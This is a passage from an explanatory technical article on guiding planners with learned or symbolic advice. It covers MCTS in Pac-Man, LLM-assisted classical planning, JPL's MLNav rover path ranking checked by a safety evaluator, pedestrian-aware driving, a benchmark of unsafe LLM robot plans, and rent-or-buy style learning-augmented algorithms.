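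average(a) + C × √(ln N / n(a))

where average(a) is the average result of action a so far, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n(a) is how many of them tried action a, and C is a constant.

The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that in 100 visits the search has gone left 90 times, with an average result of 0.6, and right 10 times, with an average of 0.5. With C = 1, left scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and right scores 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the search goes right. If right keeps averaging 0.5, the search chooses it 35 times in a row before it returns to left. Because ln N keeps growing, the search eventually retries every action, so an unlucky start can delay the discovery of the best action but can't prevent it.

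### Advice written as logic

To steer MCTS, most programmers write special rules directly into the search code. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues instead express the advice as a logical condition on paths, such as that Pac-Man never touches a ghost, and use general-purpose solvers to apply it. They call this *symbolic advice* and use it in two places.

*Selection advice* restricts which actions the search may choose inside the tree. It must hold whatever the ghosts do, so checking it requires a solver for *quantified Boolean formulas* (QBF), which alternate "for every" and "there is" conditions. A move passes if, however the ghosts respond at each step, Pac-Man always has a next move that lets him survive. *Simulation advice* restricts the random play. It requires only that Pac-Man survives on the particular path, so a *satisfiability* (SAT) solver is enough. A sampling tool built on such a solver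 then draws surviving paths almost uniformly.

The two conditions can give different results for the same move. If going left is survivable only when the red ghost happens to go up, the simulations may include that path, but the selection advice rules out the move.

Plain MCTS guarantees that, as the number of rounds grows, its estimate of the current state's value approaches the true optimum for the chosen horizon and its probability of picking an inferior action approaches zero. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues proved that selection advice preserves this convergence guarantee if it always leaves an action available and keeps a best one. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions at each step, can serve as selection advice under the same conditions.

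Simulation advice does not need such conditions because the random play only supplies a first guess at a new situation's value. Later rounds replace each guess with results from deeper in the tree, and at full depth the search uses exact rewards.

Whether safety advice keeps a best action available depends on the rewards. Suppose eating a food pellet earns 10 points and dying loses 500. If eating the pellet carries a 1% chance of death, the expected loss is 5 points, which is less than the pellet is worth. Eating it is then the best action under these rewards, and advice that forbids it violates the condition. The researchers avoid this by making the penalty for dying large enough that an unsafe move is never worthwhile. The guarantee therefore holds only if whoever sets the rewards gives safety as much weight as the advice does.

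### What the advice did for Pac-Man

The researchers tested the advice on a small Pac-Man grid with about 10¹⁶ possible states, far too many for exact methods. The search looked ten steps ahead and ran 100 rounds per move, with 100 random games for each new situation. The selection advice guaranteed safety only for the next three steps, and where even that was impossible, the search went ahead without it. These are the results against four ghosts that moved at random, as percentages of games:

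| Player | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS without advice | 17 | 59 | 24 |
| With selection advice | 25 | 54 | 21 |
| With simulation advice | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| With both | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Human players | 44 | 56 | 0 |

Simulation advice, which only biased the random play, helped far more than the advice that forbade moves. This is probably because a Pac-Man who moves at random soon runs into a ghost, so without advice even good positions look deadly. With simulation advice, the estimates are too optimistic, since the ghosts miss him in every sampled path, but the estimates still seem to separate good positions from bad ones much better than they do without it.

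When one of the four ghosts chased Pac-Man instead of wandering, advice raised the win rate only from 11% to 33%, and most games still ended in a loss. On a larger grid with random ghosts, plain MCTS won 1% of games and lost 10%. The rest were draws, in which Pac-Man survived but ran out of time. With both kinds of advice, he won 95% and lost 5%, a modest gain in safety and a very large one in reliability.

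The advice made each move about three times slower. Given the same time per move, plain MCTS won 26% of games on the small grid, far short of the 85% won with advice. The convergence guarantee explains little of this result, because 100 rounds of search cover only a tiny part of the possible futures. The measured win rates are therefore much better evidence than the theorem of how well the advice works in so short a search.

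The program was also too slow for actual play. Plain MCTS took 200 seconds per move on average. With fewer rounds and samples, the program could use both kinds of advice to choose a move in 5 seconds on a laptop and still win 76% of games.

### A network in place of the solver

Chakraborty and colleagues used their exact Pac-Man safety scores, and then the network that imitates them, as selection advice in MCTS. With the exact scores, the search kept only the moves with the highest chance of survival over the next eight steps. Calculating the scores added about 8 seconds per decision to the 9 seconds the search took. This was too slow to repeat for positions deeper in the tree, so the researchers calculated scores only for the immediate move.

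The network needed 3 milliseconds, about 2,700 times less. To train it, the researchers ran it in simulated games, found states where its scores were off by more than 0.2, added the correct scores for those states to the training data and trained it again. This concentrates the training on states that the network reaches in play and scores inaccurately.

When advice was used only for the immediate move, Pac-Man stayed safe in 71% of games with the network and 90% with the exact calculation. But the network was fast enough to use at every point in the search tree, and the search then won 87% of games, up from 55% without any selection advice.

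The training took 9,000 hours of processor time. The researchers estimate that the network saves that much time after about 4 million decisions, or roughly 40,000 games. Training would not be worthwhile for a single mission, but it might be for a large fleet of identical vehicles.

Discarding moves saves time but loses the convergence guarantee. The search keeps every move that scores at least 90% of the highest score, so at least one move always remains, but it may discard the best one. If the network gives a fatal move 0.9 and the only safe move 0.5, the search discards the safe one, and more computing time will never bring it back. Using the same scores only to bias the random play would preserve the guarantee, because convergence doesn't depend on how the search makes its first guesses.

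High accuracy on test data doesn't rule out such a mistake. The researchers give the example of a network that agrees with the exact method in every state except one, where it sends the robot into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but if the robot passes through that state in most games, it will lose most games. They therefore judged their networks by simulating whole games.

### Subgoals and draft plans

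A subgoal breaks a long search into shorter ones. Suppose a planner has three options at every step and the shortest plan has 20 steps. An uninformed search may have to consider 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion. If an adviser names a state halfway along that plan, the planner needs two searches of ten steps each, or about 118,000 sequences in total.

The saving depends on a good subgoal. In the two-route example, the halfway point of route B is reachable, but a planner that has to pass through it returns a plan that totals 6 instead of 4. If the way from there to the goal is blocked, the planner finds no plan. A required subgoal therefore prunes every plan that doesn't pass through it.

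*Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees* (Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin, 2023) restores completeness by letting the search use both subgoals and ordinary actions. The search can then still reach any plan made of ordinary actions, even if every learned subgoal is bad. On some problems that subgoals alone could already solve, the combined search needed fewer steps, despite having more options to consider. The method requires a finite list of actions, so it does not apply to choosing a steering angle, which can take any value.

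A draft plan is a longer suggestion of the same kind. A planner can test it with little computation by stepping through it in the model, confirming that each action is possible and that the last state meets the goal. If the draft passes, it is valid, though it may be longer than necessary. If it fails, the planner can search from scratch, losing only the time spent on the test. The language model's route for Perseverance was such a draft, which engineers checked with a simulator.

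### Language-model suggestions inside a planner

In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a system that consults a language model only when an ordinary planner is stuck. The system first splits the goal into parts and puts them in a workable order. For example, if block A must end up on block B and block B on block C, it places B first. The planner Fast Downward then tries to achieve each part in turn. If it runs out of time on one, the language model DeepSeek-R1 makes a suggestion, and the planner tries again from the new situation, up to about ten times.

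The researchers compared two kinds of suggestion. In *LLM4Inspire*, the model picks one action from a list of currently possible actions. In *LLM4Predict*, the model describes an intermediate state, and Fast Downward has to find a plan that reaches it. LeanPlan uses the language model once per domain, while this system may call it many times for a single task.

The table shows how many tasks each method solved within three minutes, not counting the time for calls to language models.

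| Method | Blocks (50) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward alone | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| With goal splitting, no language model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 |
| With splitting and LLM4Inspire | 37 | 42 | 17 | 15 |
| With splitting and LLM4Predict | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 35 | 13 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from splitting the goal, which needs no language model. Across all four domains, splitting alone solved 112 of the 144 tasks. LLM4Inspire, which suggests actions, solved 111, and LLM4Predict, which suggests states, solved 125, so suggested actions didn't help overall and suggested states helped somewhat. The comparison with Fast Downward also favors the other methods, because Fast Downward was configured to search for an optimal plan, while they could return any plan, which is usually much easier.

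Mystery is a transport problem in which random words replace the names of all objects and actions. On its own, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the tasks, and neither did GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Fast Downward, whose search does not depend on the names, solved 15, or half of them. The combined system solved the same 15, so the model's useless suggestions did no visible harm.

These language models date from 2025. Pereira and colleagues cite later results in which language models are competitive with classical planners on newly generated tasks, but say the plans still need outside checking.

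Yu and colleagues prove that their system solves every solvable task if repeated splitting eventually produces parts that the planner can handle. That condition assumes most of what a completeness proof would have to show. Even if it holds, the actual program stops after about ten suggestions.

They also argue that the final plan is always valid, because the planner has verified each piece. But they report that some plans in the Depot domain may have failed when the system joined the pieces, because the planner can undo part of the goal on its way to a suggested state. In the block example, the planner might take B off C to reach a suggested state and then put A on B while B stands on the table. Every move is possible and A ends up on B, but B is no longer on C. To catch this, the system would have to check the whole joined plan against the full goal.

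## How much does learned advice help, with and without a safety check?

Learned advice can make a planner more efficient without making it less safe, provided a separate safety check must still approve every action. JPL's path planner MLNav (2022) is a good test of this because its developers ran the same rover software with and without the learned ranking. Two later studies, one of simulated driving and one of language models that plan for robots, had no separate check to block bad decisions, and dangerous outcomes were common in both.

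### The planner already on Mars

MLNav adds a neural network to ENav (Enhanced Autonomous Navigation), the version of AutoNav that Perseverance uses. ENav works well without a learned model. Perseverance drives most of its distance autonomously, whereas the older Curiosity rover drove only about 6% of its distance that way, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

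*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes how ENav plans. ENav converts images from the rover's stereo cameras into a height map, a grid that stores the average measured height in each cell. It then lists candidate paths. The rover can't steer while driving, so each path consists of a turn on the spot followed by two three-metre arcs of fixed curvature. With 14 possible turns and 11 possible curvatures for each arc, there are 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths. ENav ranks them by driving time, tilt, roughness and the estimated difficulty of getting from the end of the path to the goal.

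The next step is a safety check called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation). Every 25 centimetres along a path, ACE finds the lowest and highest ground each wheel could be standing on. From these heights, it calculates bounds on the rover's tilt, the angles of its suspension and the clearance under its belly. If any bound is outside its limit, ENav rejects the path.

One check takes about 12 milliseconds on the rover's type of processor. Evaluating all 1,694 paths would require more than 22,000 checks and take over three minutes, so ENav starts at the top of the ranking and works down. In the default setting, it runs at least 275 checks, which take about 3.3 seconds, and then stops once it has a path that passes. It picks the best path that passed, and the rover drives the first metre or makes the first 30 degrees of the turn. Then the cycle starts again.

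ENav plans each manoeuvre while the rover is carrying out the previous one. If the top-ranked paths all fail, the rover may finish its manoeuvre before ENav has found the next, and it has to stop and wait. This *overthinking*, as the developers call it, slows the rover down and wears out its wheels and brakes. Curiosity had to stop and plan before every move, which is the main reason it drives itself so slowly. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gives Curiosity's speed as about 20 metres per hour, compared with a possible 120 for Perseverance.

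### A network that predicts the check

MLNav uses a neural network to find paths that are likely to pass ACE. From the height map, the network predicts the probability that ACE would reject the rover at each cell. This probability depends on the rover's heading, so the network predicts eight values per cell, one for every 45 degrees.

The developers also used ACE to label the training data, running it on every cell of 12,000 height maps from simulated terrain. They trained the network on 9,500 of these maps, and on the other 2,500 it agreed with ACE about 95% of the time. One run of the network covers the whole map, so ENav can then score any path by looking up the cells it crosses.

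ENav adds this score to each path's cost before sorting the list. The rover still drives only paths that ACE has passed, so the network's output is soft advice.

### Results on 1,500 terrains

Daftry and colleagues compared ENav and MLNav on 1,500 simulated terrains not used for training. They called a terrain benign if its slope was at most 15 degrees and rocks covered at most 7% of it, and complex otherwise.

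| | Benign: ENav | Benign: MLNav | Complex: ENav | Complex: MLNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 99.5% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Extra distance compared with a straight line | 4.4% | 3.9% | 25.4% | 20.4% |
| Checks per planning cycle | 275 | 262 | 377 | 283 |
| Cycles with overthinking | 5.3% | 2.2% | 20% | 7.1% |

The clear gains are in efficiency. On complex terrain, the rover drove about 120 metres instead of 125 to reach a goal 100 metres away, and it overthought about a third as often. Its reliability hardly changed. The success rate on complex terrain rose from 69.9% to 72.5%, which is within the margin of error of about 3 percentage points for 780 runs. On benign terrain, the success rate fell by half a point, probably only a few runs.

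Some of these gains did not require learning. Abcouwer and colleagues tested a hand-written formula that measures how steep the ground is wherever the rover's wheels might stand. On complex terrain, it cut the extra distance to 19.9%, slightly lower than with the network. But it reduced overthinking only to 14.2%, and 67.1% of runs reached the goal. The network's main advantage was predicting ACE's verdicts better.

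### Ten times fewer checks?

Daftry and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in checks on real Martian terrain, based on simulations of two stretches that Perseverance had already driven, one about 30 metres long and the other about 15. ENav averaged 284 and 271 checks per cycle on them, and MLNav averaged 42.7 and 28.3, which are reductions of 6.7-fold and 9.6-fold.

But ENav's averages are very close to 275, apparently because it still had to make at least 275 checks, even when the first path passed. MLNav had no minimum. The 1,500-terrain simulation allows a fairer comparison because the developers also ran ENav there without the minimum.

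| Checks per planning cycle | Benign | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| ENav with the minimum | 275 | 377 |
| ENav without the minimum | 74 | 216 |
| MLNav without the minimum | 39 | 90 |

On benign terrain, removing the minimum cuts the number of checks by a factor of 3.7 without any learning, and the network cuts it by a further factor of 1.9. On complex terrain, the factors are 1.7 and 2.4. The network itself therefore roughly halves the number of checks rather than reducing it tenfold.

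Without the minimum, the rover takes the first path that passes ACE, even if that path comes close to a limit. ENav may find a path with more margin if it keeps checking.

At 12 milliseconds per check, the network cuts checking time on complex terrain by 1.5 seconds per cycle, from 2.6 to 1.1. The paper gives a reduction of 3.4 seconds because it compares MLNav without the minimum to ENav with it. Running the network also takes time, which Daftry and colleagues measured at 125 milliseconds. They ran it on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a stand-in for a future space computer, but timed the checks on a RAD750, the type of processor Perseverance uses.

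If the network ran 12 times slower on the RAD750 than on the Jetson, it would use up all the time it saves. On benign terrain, where it saves only 0.4 seconds, running 3.4 times slower would be enough. The real slowdown would almost certainly be much larger, because the Jetson has a graphics processor suited to neural networks and the RAD750 does not. A newer computer would run the network quickly, but it would also speed up the checks, leaving less time to save. The number of checks is a good measure of how well the network ranks paths, but not of how many seconds a rover would gain.

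### From saved computation to completed drives

Running fewer checks doesn't by itself help the rover reach its goal. Without the minimum, ENav succeeded on 69.0% of complex runs and MLNav on 69.3%, although MLNav used less than half as many checks. Reliability improved only when the developers used the saved checks to consider a larger set of paths.

| Complex terrain | Runs that reached the goal | Checks per cycle | Cycles with overthinking |
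|---|---|---|---|
| ENav, original paths, with the minimum | 69.9% | 377 | 20% |
| MLNav, original paths | 69.3% | 90 | 6.5% |
| MLNav, more turns and curvatures | 73.9% | 142 | 10.3% |
| MLNav, arcs of one, two and three metres | 78.8% | 317 | 12.6% |
| MLNav, paths reaching nine metres ahead | 59.9% | 164 | 15.6% |

A larger set of paths helps because the original 1,694 may not include one that fits through a gap between two rocks. The version with arcs of different lengths has 11 × 15 × 11 × 7 = 12,705 paths, one of which might fit. But the planner can't check them all, so a good path is useful only if it ranks near the top.

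An invented example shows how much the ranking matters. A path six metres long needs 24 checks, so 275 checks cover about 11 paths. If each of the top 11 has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, the planner has a 69% chance of finding at least one that passes. If better ranking raises each path's chance to 20%, the planner's chance rises to 91%.

The rise to 78.8% is well outside the margin of error, and MLNav still needed fewer checks than ENav did with its original paths. However, the developers did not run ENav with the larger set, so the network may account for only part of the improvement. Ranking 12,705 paths also takes longer than ranking 1,694, and the number of checks doesn't reflect that extra time.

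The drop to 59.9% shows that planning further ahead can make a rover less reliable. Daftry and colleagues suggest that height estimates are much less accurate nine metres away and that errors from wheel slip add up over the longer distance. Another possible cause is that this version discarded the only passable route. To keep the number of paths manageable, it extended only the path with the best-ranked second arc for each combination of turn and first arc. Abcouwer and colleagues say that better pruning might improve the result.

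### Why safety depends on the checker

No run failed because the rover violated a safety limit; every failure was a timeout or a failure to find a path. Daftry and colleagues call the absence of violations their most significant result, although the test can't rule out rare ones. The result is also evidence about ACE more than about the network, since ENav had no violations either.

Without ACE, the rover would have acted on the network's mistakes. On complex terrain, MLNav's 90 checks per cycle are equivalent to 3.7 whole paths, so its first choice must often have failed. Some of the rejected paths were probably safe, because ACE assumes worst-case wheel positions. But a rover relying on the network alone would have driven them all, with no check on which were safe.

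The network's 95% agreement with ACE is also not enough for it to replace ACE. If its errors were independent, it would be right about all 24 positions on a path only about 30% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the errors probably cluster around rocks, but errors also matter most there.

ACE can also fail, because it uses the same height map as the network. Each cell of the map stores only an average height, so a narrow rock could fail to show up.

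### MLNav since 2022

The evidence for MLNav still comes from simulation. Daftry and colleagues aimed to bring it to level 4 of NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, where a component works in a laboratory, and planned to test it next on a rover on Earth. Later accounts of Perseverance's driving, such as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), credit ENav and don't mention MLNav.

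JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) describes later tests on Earth of a different kind of learned driving. Engineers used simulations to train ERNEST, a four-wheeled prototype that can lift its wheels over obstacles. It then crossed sand ripples, piles of rubble, steps and steep slopes on its own at a JPL test site. ERNEST's learned model decides how the rover moves, whereas MLNav's network only ranks paths. JPL gives no success or failure rate for these trials.

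Faster planning also would not remove every limit on a rover's range. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that Perseverance's longest autonomous drive was about 700 metres over three days, because uncertainty about the rover's position grew as it drove. JPL has addressed this with software that lets the rover determine its position.

### Advice that ends the search early

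Traffic is harder to plan for, because pedestrians move and a parked car may hide them. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) presents a planner for self-driving cars in such conditions. It models driving as a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the planner can't observe the whole state. For example, the car may detect where a pedestrian is but not where they want to go. The planner therefore works with a *belief*, a probability for each possible state.

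HyPlan first predicts where the pedestrians will go and plans a path around them. This path determines the steering. A second planner then decides whether to accelerate, brake or keep the same speed. It builds a tree of possible actions and observations, and for each belief in the tree it calculates an upper and a lower estimate of the future reward. As long as the two estimates are far apart, it keeps searching from that belief.

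A neural network, which learned from the planner's decisions in training, supplies the upper estimate U and a confidence φ between 0 and 1. HyPlan calculates the lower estimate L as

L = (1 − φ) × L₀ + φ × U

where L₀ is a cautious hand-written estimate that assumes a collision. Suppose U is 100 and L₀ is 0. With a confidence of 0.9, L is 90, and the gap of 10 may be small enough for the planner to stop. With a confidence of 0.2, the gap is 80 and the planner searches further. HyPlan saves time this way in situations the network has learned to judge well. If the network is confident and wrong, though, the search may stop before it reaches a collision further down the tree.

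HyPlan therefore estimates how reliable the network is by running it ten times, each time with different parts randomly switched off, and measuring how much the answers vary. It then corrects this measure using the network's actual errors on a separate set of scenes, a step called *calibration*.

The researchers tested HyPlan on about half of roughly 23,000 simulated scenes in which a pedestrian crosses the road. The scenes belong to nine scenarios that a German accident study identified as especially critical. The table compares HyPlan with three of the six other systems they tested. The planner alone is IS-DESPOT, an existing POMDP planner. The network alone is HyPlan's own network, and LEADER is an earlier planner that also uses learned advice.

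| System | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Network alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| LEADER | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan crashed a third less often than the planner alone and needed about a third less computing time. It crashed slightly less often than LEADER, though the difference is too small to draw much from, and had only about half as many near misses. But it was the slowest of the seven systems to reach the goal. The researchers attribute this to more cautious driving, which may also explain part of its better safety record. HyPlan still crashed in about one scene in eight. The scenes are deliberately difficult, so this isn't an estimate of how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

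The network reduced the average search from 543 beliefs to 16, but running it took 117 of the remaining 150 milliseconds of planning time. As with MLNav, counting only the work avoided makes the advice look more efficient than it is.

The researchers also tested HyPlan with parts removed. Without calibration, the network was overconfident and the planner stopped searching too early. This version was the fastest and the least safe. The safest version kept calibration but never ended a search early on the network's advice, and it was the slowest. HyPlan therefore gives up some safety for speed, because no separate checker vets the chosen action. MLNav has such a checker, so a badly calibrated network would mainly have slowed planning.

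### Valid plans that cause harm

Language models can write a whole plan for a robot to carry out. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such plans are dangerous. Its benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks based on household chores, records of injuries and social norms.

In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Either putting it on the table or shutting it in a drawer meets the goal, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach. DESPITE attaches danger conditions to actions, so placing a knife on a table is dangerous if a child is near that table. A program counts how many such conditions a plan triggers, and a valid plan is safe only if the count is zero. The language model receives the fact that a child is near the table, but not the rule that makes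 placing the knife there dangerous.

The main test covered 23 models available in November 2025, on 1,044 tasks that an earlier round had shown to be difficult.

| Model | Valid plans | Valid and safe | Valid but dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
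| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced only 0.4% invalid plans, but more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. Nearly all the best planners' failures were safety failures.

To test whether larger models avoid danger better, the researchers ran every plan, including invalid ones, as if each action were possible and recorded whether it triggered a danger. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 100 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 3B. Its share of valid plans was 52 percentage points higher, but it avoided danger in only 52% of its plans, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Across the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of valid plans and 4.5 points to the share that avoided danger.

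Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. For the same reason, they produced more plans that were both workable and dangerous. The smallest Llama model was nearly harmless because a robot could carry out almost none of its plans.

Three commercial reasoning models avoided danger in 72% to 81% of tasks, while no open-source model exceeded 57%. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because some of the open-source models were also reasoning models. Developers publish too little about their training methods for Zhang and colleagues to identify the cause.

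The models had more trouble avoiding social dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service, than physical ones. GPT-5 planned safely in 87% of tasks with a physical danger and 64% of those with a social one. In a smaller test, the researchers added irrelevant actions to the task descriptions. GPT-5-mini still produced valid plans almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 23 percentage points. Real homes contain many irrelevant options, so tests that leave them out may make a model look safer than it would be in use.

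These models would produce dangerous plans less often in general than they do on the difficult tasks. Some of the dangers are debatable. For example, the benchmark counts it as dangerous to pour cleaning fluid onto a cloth before wiping a television, because the cloth might drip on the screen. A language model wrote the tasks and their danger conditions, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that passed the automatic tests.

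Zhang and colleagues tested the models without an external checker, whereas Perseverance's language-model routes went through a simulator and human review first. An ordinary validity check would not have caught the plan to put the knife on the table, because that plan is possible and achieves the goal. A checker with DESPITE's danger conditions could have rejected every dangerous plan in the benchmark. Gemini would then have completed 71.3% of the tasks safely and stopped on the rest, unless it found a safe plan on another attempt, so its mistakes would have made it less reliable rather than less safe.

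Such a checker is much harder to build for a real home than for a rover. ACE can protect a rover from rough ground by calculating a few quantities, such as tilt and clearance. In a home, someone would have to anticipate every dangerous combination, such as a child and a knife, and the robot would have to detect the child.

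## What does it cost to follow wrong advice?

Even if a safety checker catches every dangerous action, wrong advice still causes losses. A rover loses time on paths that the checker rejects, and a factory that trusts a bad price forecast pays too much for electricity. The theory of *learning-augmented algorithms*, also known as algorithms with predictions, puts limits on such losses. The advice is usually a prediction, for example of tomorrow's prices. Some guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the prediction.

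### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Let x be the fact that the adviser tries to predict, and y the prediction. ALG(x, y) is what the algorithm ends up paying, and OPT(x) is the lowest cost that anyone who knew x in advance could achieve. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define two ratios:

consistency = the highest value of ALG(x, x) / OPT(x) over all x

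worst-case robustness = the highest value of ALG(x, y) / OPT(x) over all x and y

Consistency and worst-case robustness both compare an algorithm's cost with the lowest possible cost. Consistency applies when the prediction is correct, and robustness when it is as harmful as possible. Lower values are better, and a value of 1 means the algorithm achieves the lowest possible cost. An algorithm with a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3 has a cost at most 1.5 times the lowest possible when the prediction is correct, and at most three times the lowest possible for any prediction.

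Most real predictions fall somewhere between these extremes. An algorithm is *smooth* if its cost rises gradually with the prediction error η, which is often |x − y|:

ALG(x, y) / OPT(x) ≤ f(η)

Here f equals the consistency when the error is zero and grows with the error. Smoothness alone sets no upper limit. When A\* uses an inadmissible heuristic, for example, only the size of the largest overestimate limits the plan's extra cost. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), therefore treats robustness as a separate property that needs its own proof.

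### Rent or buy

The standard example is a team that needs a machine for an unknown number of days. Renting costs 1 a day, and buying costs 10. With perfect foresight, the team would rent if it needed the machine for fewer than 10 days and otherwise buy it on the first day.

Without a prediction, the team can rent for nine days and buy on day 10. It then pays at most 19 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9. If the team trusts a prediction completely, it buys on day 1 when the adviser predicts a long need and never buys otherwise. When the adviser is right, the team pays the least possible. But if the adviser predicts a short need and the need lasts 1,000 days, the team pays 1,000 instead of 10, and the ratio keeps growing if the need lasts longer.

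A rule from 2018 lies between these two. It uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the adviser predicts at least 10 days, the team buys on day 10λ, and otherwise it buys on day 10/λ. With λ = 0.5, the team buys on day 5 or day 20.

| Prediction | Actual need | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 days or more | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
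| Long | Ends on day 5 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Short | Less than 10 days | Rent only | The same | 1 |
| Short | 20 days or more | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The general limits follow from the same cases. Let B be the purchase price.

- **Correct long prediction.** The team rents for less than λB days and then pays B, so its total is below (1 + λ)B. The lowest possible cost is B, so the ratio is below 1 + λ.
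- **Wrong long prediction.** The worst outcome is that the need ends on the day the team buys. The team has again paid less than (1 + λ)B, but renting throughout would have cost about λB. The ratio is at most (1 + λ)/λ, which equals 1 + 1/λ.
- **Correct short prediction.** The team rents throughout, which is the best choice.
- **Wrong short prediction.** The team rents for less than B/λ days and may then pay B as well. The lowest possible cost is B, so the ratio is again below 1 + 1/λ.

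The consistency is therefore at most 1 + λ and the worst-case robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. Changing λ improves one and worsens the other:

| λ | Buy on day (long / short prediction) | Highest ratio if correct | Highest ratio if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 / 100 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 | 2 / 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 / 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 8 / 13 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10 / 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

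With λ = 1, the team ignores the prediction. According to Zhao and colleagues, no rule without randomness can beat this trade-off when the purchase price is large.

The theory doesn't determine which λ to choose, because the best choice depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose the need always turns out to be either five days or very long. After a long prediction, the team pays 14 with λ = 0.5, whether or not the adviser is right. If it ignored the prediction, it would pay 19 when the adviser is right and 5 when the adviser is wrong. Following the advice is cheaper on average only if at least 64% of the long predictions are correct.

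This rule is also smooth. Zhao and colleagues give its full bound as

ratio ≤ the smaller of 1 + 1/λ and 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT)

If the adviser predicts 10 days and the need ends on day 9, the team pays 14 instead of 9, a ratio of 1.6. If the need ends on day 7, the ratio is 2.0.

### When a small error costs as much as a large one

An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm has better consistency without worse robustness, or the reverse. Benomar and Perchet show that such an algorithm can still be *brittle*, meaning even the smallest error in the advice can make it perform as badly as its worst-case guarantee allows.

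One example is searching along a line, as when a robot has to find a gas leak in a long tunnel without knowing which way to go. It can drive 1 metre to the right and come back, then 2 metres to the left and back, then 4 metres to the right, and so on. Because the distance doubles each time, the robot drives at most nine times the direct distance to the leak. If it has a prediction of where the leak is, it can time and scale these trips so that one of them ends there. It then drives at most three times the direct distance if the prediction is correct, and still at most nine times if it is wrong.

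Suppose the adviser predicts a leak 64 metres to the right. The robot first makes its six shorter trips, which add up to 126 metres, and then drives 64 metres to the right. If the leak is there, it has driven 190 metres. If the leak is at 65 metres, the robot turns round one metre short of it, explores 128 metres to the left and then drives back to the leak, for a total of 575 metres. An error of 1.5% in the prediction roughly triples the distance.

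Benomar and Perchet's remedy is to aim beyond the prediction by a random distance whose size depends on a parameter ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the robot drives on average at most 4 times the direct distance if the prediction is correct, up from 3, but at most 4.4 times with the one-metre error, down from 8.8. The worst case stays at 9 times.

A fixed margin also works if someone knows how large the errors usually are. If the robot made every trip 5% longer, it would drive 196 metres to a leak at 64 metres and 197 metres to one at 65 metres. But the distance would jump again once the error exceeded 5%. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) uses a similar idea for selling at the best price. It counts predictions within a chosen tolerance as accurate, then finds the best trade-off between robustness and this more tolerant form of consistency.

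An algorithm can be both Pareto-optimal and smooth in some problems but not in others. In one-way trading, where a trader exchanges a sum gradually at changing prices, researchers have proved that every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle. Li and colleagues report that later work found an algorithm with both properties for the case where the trader has to sell everything at a single price.

Smoothness can also conflict with other goals. In the rent-or-buy problem, the rule waits until day 20 to buy after a short prediction. Buying on day 10 instead would cost the same if the prediction is correct, because the need ends before then, and would reduce the highest ratio from 2.9 to 1.9. But if the adviser predicts nine days and the need lasts ten, the team would pay 19 instead of the 10 it pays under the original rule. Benomar and Perchet also found a conflict with average cost. They compared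 versions of the rule that have the same consistency and robustness but differ in smoothness. If the prediction leads to the right choice at least half the time, the smoothest version has the highest average cost.

### Actions that nobody can undo

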